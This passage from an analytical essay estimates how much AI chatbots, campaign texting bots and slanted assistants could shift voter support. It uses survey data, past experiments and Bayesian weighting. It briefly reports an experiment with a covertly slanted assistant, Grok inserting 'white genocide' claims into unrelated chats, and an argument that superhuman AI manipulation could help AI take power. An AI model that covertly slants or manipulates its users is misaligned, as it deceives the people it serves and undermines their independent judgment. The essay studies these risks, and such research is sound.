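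The placebo design that Kalla and Broockman used for canvassing would work much better. Once a voter replied, the system would randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, perhaps about how to register. With 20,000 conversations, the standard error would be about 0.7 points if everyone answered a later survey and about 1.6 points if one in five did. Judging by Vector Political's own figures, a single company already appears to hold enough conversations for this.

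Until someone runs such a test, the best forecast comes from canvassing and the direct trials. Suppose a pro-tax campaign texts every voter, 1 percent have a real conversation, and support among them rises by 3 percentage points. Overall support then rises by 0.03 points. That could matter in a very close referendum, but it is far smaller than the effect most warnings about AI persuasion imply.

### Assistants that people already consult

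A company with a popular assistant doesn't have to buy attention, because its users come with their own questions. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 24 percent of American adults used chatbots every day, 25 percent used them less often and 51 percent did not use them. In the same survey, 13 percent used them for news and about one in ten for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

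Far fewer people asked about the November 2026 midterm elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of adults were using chatbots for this in mid-October. The share was 11 percent among adults under 50 and 4 percent among older people, who vote at higher rates. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists what the 8 percent wanted:

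| Purpose | Share of those using chatbots for election information |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | 76% |
| Checking claims they had met elsewhere | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 40% |
| Registering, polling places or voting by mail | 40% |

About 3 percent of all adults therefore asked for help choosing a candidate. That is still roughly eight million people, and many may have asked about contests where persuasion is easiest. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found several voters who relied on chatbots for lower-level races with little news coverage.

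The audience for AI summaries in search results is much larger. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. People see them without choosing to use a chatbot, but each summary is usually a short text on whatever they searched for, and most searches have nothing to do with politics.

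The share of Americans who get news from chatbots is small but growing. In August 2025, 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 percent never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that the share had since risen.

People also report their media use inaccurately, which makes persuasion harder to measure. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for such errors in data from the 1980 presidential campaign and found strong effects of media exposure, especially to network television news. Studies that ignored the errors had mostly found no effects. Researchers who ask people how often they consult a chatbot could underestimate its influence in the same way. The companies' usage records would be more accurate.

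### What limits the effect of a large audience

Rival campaigns compete for the same attention. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes received five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed" by them. Chen and colleagues note that ads tend to cost more as an election approaches because more campaigns bid for them. If every campaign has a cheap and persuasive chatbot, they will compete for the same few willing voters, and each conversation may cost more.

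Campaigns have also started to compete over what AI companies' assistants tell voters. In NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, researchers compared chatbots' answers about the two candidates for a Senate seat in Georgia. The chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's web pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. Writing better web pages costs far less than buying millions of conversations, but the opposing campaign can do it too.

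In an April 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 56 percent never used one to learn about politics. This distrust probably keeps the audience small, but it may do less to protect people who ask chatbots for political advice anyway, since they are likely to be the ones who trust chatbots most.

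An assistant can also replace other sources. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports an analysis of Google searches in March 2025, which found that users were less likely to click on links to other websites when an AI summary appeared. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of search that produce summaries. An assistant that replaces a newspaper with the same slant has a net effect close to zero. But if it replaces a mixture of sources, its users hear fewer opposing arguments, and the studies of NTV and Fox News suggest that this makes a slanted source more influential.

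The assistant's owner also decides how it may answer. NPR reports that when one voter asked ChatGPT about his ballot, it offered to compare candidates by his criteria but wrote that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it monitors its models for political bias. Such rules don't always hold. Chatbots were recommending candidates shortly before the midterms, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The rules also offer no protection if the owner wants the assistant to take a side.

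Governments can limit the audience indirectly by requiring disclosure. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is talking with a virtual assistant. In experiments, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive, so these laws will matter mainly if they lead people to stop replying.

### Cheap print, broadcasting and email

Earlier technologies also made it much cheaper to send a persuasive message. By the late nineteenth century, steam presses and cheap paper let American publishers sell millions of newspapers a day, many of them openly partisan. Yet Gentzkow and colleagues found that such papers changed the votes of fewer than 3 percent of their readers. Broadcasting then let persuaders reach millions of people at once. The early assumption was that "exposure equaled persuasion", as Krugman put it in a study of television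 advertising, but it did not last.

Email reduced the cost of a message almost to zero. David Nickerson reported in 2007 that emails urging people to vote had not raised turnout in 13 field experiments. In 2008, computer scientists led by Chris Kanich took over part of a spam network and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising a fake online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything. Spam can still be profitable because each message costs so little. As a result, people receive a lot of it and have learned to ignore it.

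Response rates for AI texting could easily fall as more campaigns use it, as they did for email. Replies in 2026 may be unusually common because the technique is new, so a forecaster who expects every campaign to use it in 2028 should assume a lower reply rate.

The comparison is less reassuring for an assistant that people choose to use every day. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) notes that most studies test at most a few percent of a person's lifetime media exposure, so media's total influence could be far larger than any experiment has measured. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week, but calculated that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. The history of cheap media is good evidence that sending more messages doesn't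 make each one more persuasive, but weaker evidence about a single source that takes up much of someone's attention.

### Adjusting a forecast for scale

AI's ability to hold millions of conversations at once is a reason to raise the estimate of how many people it reaches, but not the estimate of its effect on each person. A forecaster can multiply the share of voters reached by the average lasting effect on each, then reduce the result to account for rivals and for the sources that AI replaces. The table shows the multiplication for the carbon tax, using the American figures, without those reductions.

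| Route | Share of voters reached | Lasting effect on each | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts to every voter | 1% | 3 points | 0.03 points |
| Assistants that argue for the tax when asked | 8% | 3 points | 0.24 points |
| Search summaries that favour the tax | 77% | 0.3 points | 0.23 points |

The 0.3 is based on a guess, which nobody has tested, that a slanted summary has a tenth of the effect of a conversation. The 77 percent is too high here, because many of those people would never search for anything about the tax. But the example shows that a weak influence on most of the country can matter as much as a strong influence on the few who ask. The second row assumes that every major assistant takes the same side. If only one assistant with a quarter of the users did, the change would be 0.06 points.

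The forecast based on partisan television is also lower at current usage. It was a rise in support of 0.5 to 1.8 points, if 30 percent of voters regularly ask an assistant about the news. In early 2026, 13 percent of Americans used chatbots for news, which reduces the range to about 0.2 to 0.8 points.

For a later referendum, audience size is the figure most likely to change. If the share of voters who ask chatbots about elections grew from 8 to 40 percent, the estimate in the second row would rise from 0.24 to 1.2 points even if the models did not improve. A forecaster should update the usage figures before each forecast and use a wide range for a vote several years away.

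## Combining the classes into a forecast and checking it

Multiplying reach by lasting effect gives a first estimate, but forecasters who start from different reference classes will still get different answers. These steps help them combine the answers and find out where they disagree:

1. Split the forecast into three factors, so that change in support = reach × immediate effect × share retained. Reach is the share of voters who receive the message. The immediate effect measures how far they accept it, and the share retained is how much of that effect remains on voting day.
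2. Choose a reference class for each factor. Usage surveys suit reach, trials of language models suit the immediate effect, and follow-up surveys suit retention.
3. Give each factor a range and work out the range of the result.
4. If several classes are plausible, calculate a forecast from each, put the forecasts in the same unit and take a weighted average.
5. Repeat the calculation with the weights a critic would choose.

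Some reference classes cover two factors at once. The Fox News estimates measure votes cast after up to four years of viewing, so they already include any fading of the effect. Multiplying them by the share of the effect retained would count that fading twice.

For single conversations, the follow-up surveys suggest that about 40 percent of the effect remains after a month and 15 percent after ten months. One experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found no fading. About 50 people talked with a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgments and with a neutral one. On an index of how far judgments moved, the gap between the two chatbots was 0.107 immediately afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later. The sample was small and the delay short, so this result is a reason to raise the top of the range for a vote in the next few weeks, but not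 to assume that effects last a year.

Forecasters often make the final range too wide by multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones. Suppose each of the three factors could be half or double its best guess. The extremes would be one-eighth of the central forecast and eight times it, but all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, in either direction. It should be wider if the errors have a common cause. For example, a dull chatbot would both attract fewer people and persuade fewer of them.

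A forecaster who has estimated the likely error of each class can weight each class by one over the square of its error. Errors of 1, 1 and 2 points would give weights of 44, 44 and 11 percent. If the error estimates are guesses, it is more honest to pick round weights and explain the reasons for them.

### A campaign bot advertised to four million voters

Suppose the campaign for a carbon tax shows four million voters an ad offering a dollar to anyone who talks with its chatbot. Chen and colleagues got 73 real conversations from 8,253 people who saw such an ad. At that rate, the campaign would get about 35,400 conversations (4,000,000 × 73 / 8,253). The table shows how many people those conversations would win over under different assumptions about the lasting effect.

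| Assumption | People won over |
|---|---|
| 5 points, the effect a month later in a paid experiment | 1,770 |
| 60% of that effect survives in ordinary life | 1,060 |
| 14% of it survives | 250 |
| 1.1 points, for a candidate in a general election | 390 |

The first three rows count people who come to support a policy, which is not the same as a vote. The 14 percent is also a poor fit because it was the experts' median guess about a video ad. The 60 percent suits typed conversations better, though it also rests on judgment. The last row scales up the average effect of canvassing near an election to account for AI's lead over canvassers.

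If the number of conversations could be wrong by a factor of two and the lasting effect by a factor of three, the range around 1,060 runs from about 290 to 3,900. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so a gain of this size can occasionally decide an election. But even 3,900 is only a tenth of a percent of the people who saw the ad.

The calculation also leaves out votes the bot loses. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A screenshot of one such promise could reach far more people than the bot does.

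### A slanted assistant that 40 percent of adults use

Suppose that 40 percent of adults use an assistant whose owner wants the carbon tax to pass, and that half of all adults already support the tax. Three reference classes give three forecasts.

| Class | Calculation | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign ads and contact in general elections | 0.40 × 0 | About 0 points |
| One AI conversation, ten months later | 0.40 × 1.9 | About 0.8 points |
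| Partisan news | 0.40 × 0.116 × 0.5 | About 2.3 points |

Strictly speaking, these numbers are in different units. The campaign experiments measured the share of people choosing a candidate, the 1.9 is an average movement on a 100-point agreement scale, and the 0.116 is a persuasion rate. If opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, a movement of 1.9 scale points adds about 2.5 percentage points to the share who agree, which raises the middle forecast from 0.8 to 1.0. The correction is small here, but it could be larger for a policy with little opposition or little support.

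The two audiences are also defined differently. The 11.6 percent rate for Fox News counts only people who watched for at least half an hour, while the 40 percent includes anyone who uses the assistant for anything. Using a looser definition of a viewer, DellaVigna and Kaplan found a rate of 3.4 percent, which would cut the partisan news forecast from 2.3 points to 0.7.

The next table keeps the original three forecasts and changes only the weights, which are for ads, conversation and partisan news in that order.

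| Weights | Average forecast | Weight on an effect above 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.4 points | 10% |
| Equal | 1.0 points | 33% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 1.8 points | 70% |

The highest forecast is more than four times the lowest, although all three forecasters agree about the audience and every past study. The last column matters if the referendum is close. With equal weights, the forecaster should give the assistant about a one-in-three chance of overcoming a 1.5-point deficit in support, because a third of the weight is on a class that predicts 2.3 points. The average of 1.0 points, taken alone, would suggest that the assistant couldn't overcome the deficit.

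Much of the spread comes from the zero in the first row, which is for contests between well-known candidates. If the parties have not taken sides on the tax, the ballot measure experiments are a better match. They found an effect of about 3 points among people reached, which replaces the zero with 0.40 × 3, or 1.2 points. The three sets of weights then give 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the forecasts nearly agree. Two forecasters who are arguing about weights may actually disagree about whether the tax is a partisan issue, which polls can help settle.

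For a partisan contest, an estimate of zero effect has some support even when people see many messages. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only a minimal effect.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tests the whole scenario more directly. When they treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote, the hidden persuasion raised support by about 1 percentage point among people who had the slanted assistant, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. If 40 percent of adults had such an assistant, overall support would rise by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.5. The partisan news forecast of 2.3 points is above that interval.

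The main obstacle was getting users to encounter the slanted assistant's views on basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone with the assistant to come across them, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had come across the subject, and it had appeared in about 3.4 percent of conversations. People could be persuaded on this topic, since a single openly persuasive conversation produced a gain of 21 points.

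The experiment doesn't settle the question, because Fox News was open about its subject and had up to four years to influence viewers. An assistant's owner could also make it argue more forcefully, but would risk losing users. The slanted assistant's hints were restrained, yet participants who had it rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still used it as much as the control group did during the study.

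### Rare harms that an average hides

An average effect can be close to zero while a few people come to serious harm. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot draw one regular user in 10,000 into a dangerous delusion. An experiment with 3,000 people would have a 74 percent chance of including no such case. When researchers see no cases among n people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, which is one in 1,000 for this experiment. About 64 million American adults use chatbots every day. Among them, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 6,400 people, and one in 1,000 would mean 64,000.

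Doctors' case reports, complaints and companies' own records are more useful here, just as drug regulators use reports of side effects too rare for a clinical trial to find. But some of the people in these records would have become ill anyway, and nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many similar people used a chatbot and were fine.

High-control groups such as the Unification Church are a useful reference class for the pattern of effects, but not for the rate. The Church kept very few of its workshop guests but transformed the lives of those who stayed. Simon and Altay think intense attachments to chatbots are still unusual, and they point out that there is little evidence that people adopt their romantic partners' politics. This is a good reason to lower the forecast of AI companions' average effect, but it is weak evidence about the worst cases, because partners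 who cut someone off from family and friends are also unusual.

Such harm can be unintentional. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive says he worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

Another rare outcome is that one slanted assistant becomes nearly everybody's source of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility of companies tilting political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The best reference classes for this are Russian television in 1999 and German radio after the Nazis took it over, where a slanted source faced little competition. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5 percent chance that one such assistant reaches 80 percent of adults and moves its users by 10 points. If that happened,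 support would rise by 8 points overall. Multiplying by the 5 percent chance gives 0.4 points, as much as the entire forecast that puts most of the weight on ads. Adding the two and reporting 0.8 would be misleading, since neither scenario predicts that. The forecaster should report "about 0.4 points, with a one in 20 chance of about 8".

There is already a small precedent for a change of slant. In May 2025, according to Velez and colleagues, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. People noticed at once. Simon and Altay expect a similar backlash to all but the subtlest attempts. But a backlash threatens a company less if its users have nowhere else to go, so if one company came to dominate the market, a forecaster might reasonably raise the 5 percent to 15.

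Some people worry about outcomes that have little to do with public opinion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI systems could soon manipulate people better than any human can, and that this ability would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take power from people. A persuader with that aim may need only one engineer or official to give in. Fraud and the recruitment of spies are closer comparisons than election advertising, because the persuader can keep trying new targets. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. An average effect of only one point among survey participants would therefore not be reassuring about this risk.

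### The warnings about 2024

Past forecasts offer some evidence about whose weights to trust. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI to do great damage. Calvet-Bademunt recalls that European Commission vice president Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. Others spoke of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

Simon and Altay collected the evidence on AI misinformation in elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election campaign and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India contained AI-generated material. In the United States, about 6 percent of the election misinformation in one collection involved AI. Real incidents did occur, including robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told up to 20,000 voters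 in New Hampshire not to vote. But plain lies and old photographs with false captions were far more common.

Few of the warnings named an event and a probability, so they are hard to score fairly. Forecasters usually use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance that AI would change the result of a major election would score 0.49 if it didn't, and someone who said 5 percent would score 0.0025. A warning like "an atomic bomb" can't be scored because it names neither an event nor a probability. In 2018 a group of researchers did better by betting on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get two million views that year before anyone debunked it, and the sceptics won.

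Checking even a precise forecast would require agreement about what caused the result. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be planning fraud, and his pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay attribute the result mainly to existing divisions and distrust, but nobody can rerun the election without the recording to test this.

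Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, accept that the predicted catastrophe didn't happen but argue that poor data, especially on political ads, leaves the true effect unknown. Simon and Altay also want better data, but they argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in gaps between polls and results or in unusual turnout. That argument counts against a sudden, very large effect but not a gradual one, because voters who changed their minds in September would have told pollsters so in October, and the polls would have matched the result. Simon and Altay conclude only that the evidence excludes strong effects, not subtle ones.

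The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted by making platforms, journalists and voters more careful, a possibility Simon and Altay grant. During the 2024 campaign, an essay in Just Security had already cautioned against "premature self-congratulation and complacency".

I think the larger limitation for this forecast is that the evidence from 2024 mostly concerns fake pictures, recordings and posts.

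In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news or information, so the record of 2024 hardly tests forecasts about assistants. It is still a good reason to discount people who predicted a flood of effective deepfakes. Simon has since changed his view of how persuasive AI is. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes recent models as very good at persuasion, but still argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder.

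### Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", according to Smartprix's *Sam Altman Expresses Concerns About AI’s Superhuman Persuasion Abilities*. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved him right. That was too early, since the comparisons available at the time mostly found AI about as persuasive as people. The 2026 contests are much better evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individuals, including the world-class debaters, and none of the estimates exceeded AI's.

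AI is already superhuman at persuasion if that means beating the best available experts in typed conversations with strangers, but not if it means persuading people in ways no human could. Linch, who is more worried than most, still places current AI well within the human range. Altman's order of events looks right so far, but he gave no date for "well before", and "strange outcomes" could describe almost anything.

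His prediction was also only about the ability to persuade. A forecaster who treated it as a prediction of influence would have correctly raised their estimate of the immediate effect but overlooked how few people start a political conversation with a chatbot.

### The 2026 midterms

A month before the American midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the kind of warning people gave in 2024. Campaigns did use far more AI this time. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. But these are still ads, and the count measures only spending, so it gives no reason to think they persuade better than ads made with a camera.

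Researchers learned more about reach. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18 percent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). People asked for facts much more often than for judgments. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 percent the user asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who asked at least once over the campaign must be higher.

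By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an estimate of how many votes chatbots had changed. Forecasters can therefore use the midterms to improve their estimates of chatbots' reach, but not to score their forecasts of chatbots' effect on votes.

### Which observations should change the weights

Bayes' rule gives a way to update the weights. The new weight of each class is proportional to its old weight multiplied by how probable the new observation would be if that class were the right guide. For an experiment that measures the effect on users, that probability is roughly proportional to

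exp(−(x − m)² / (2(s² + d²))),

where x is the observed effect, m is the effect the class predicts, s is the standard error of the experiment, and d is an allowance for differences between the experiment and the situation in the forecast.

For the slanted assistant, the classes of ads, a single conversation and partisan news predict effects of 0, 1.9 and 5.8 points on each user. Velez and colleagues observed 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.4. If their experiment were a perfect match (d = 0), a forecaster who began with equal weights would have to cut the weight on partisan news from 33 percent to almost nothing. Eight weeks of passing hints is too little evidence for so large a cut. With d at 3 points, the weights become 42 percent for ads, 43 for a single conversation and 15 for partisan news, and the forecast falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points. That is a reasonable central estimate,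 with a range from zero to about 2.5.

The table starts from these updated weights. For the yearlong trial, it uses an assumed standard error of 1.4 points and sets d at 1.5 because the match would be closer.

| New observation | Weight on partisan news | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.7 points |
| A yearlong trial of an openly slanted assistant moves users by 6 points | About 70% | 1.8 points |
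| The same trial finds no effect | Below 1% | 0.3 points |
| Usage records show that 13 percent of adults, not 40, hear the assistant's views | 15% | 0.2 points |
| An election result agrees with the polls | About 15% | 0.7 points |

The last row changes nothing because all three classes are compatible with accurate polls. For the campaign bot, the most useful evidence would come from a placebo-controlled trial like those Kalla and Broockman ran for canvassing. If it found a lasting effect of 3 points, that figure should replace both the 5 points and the guess about how much of them survives in ordinary life.

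The allowance d is a judgment, so someone who dislikes a result can decide afterwards that the experiment was a poor match. Forecasters who disagree should therefore settle on a value for d before the trial's results are out.
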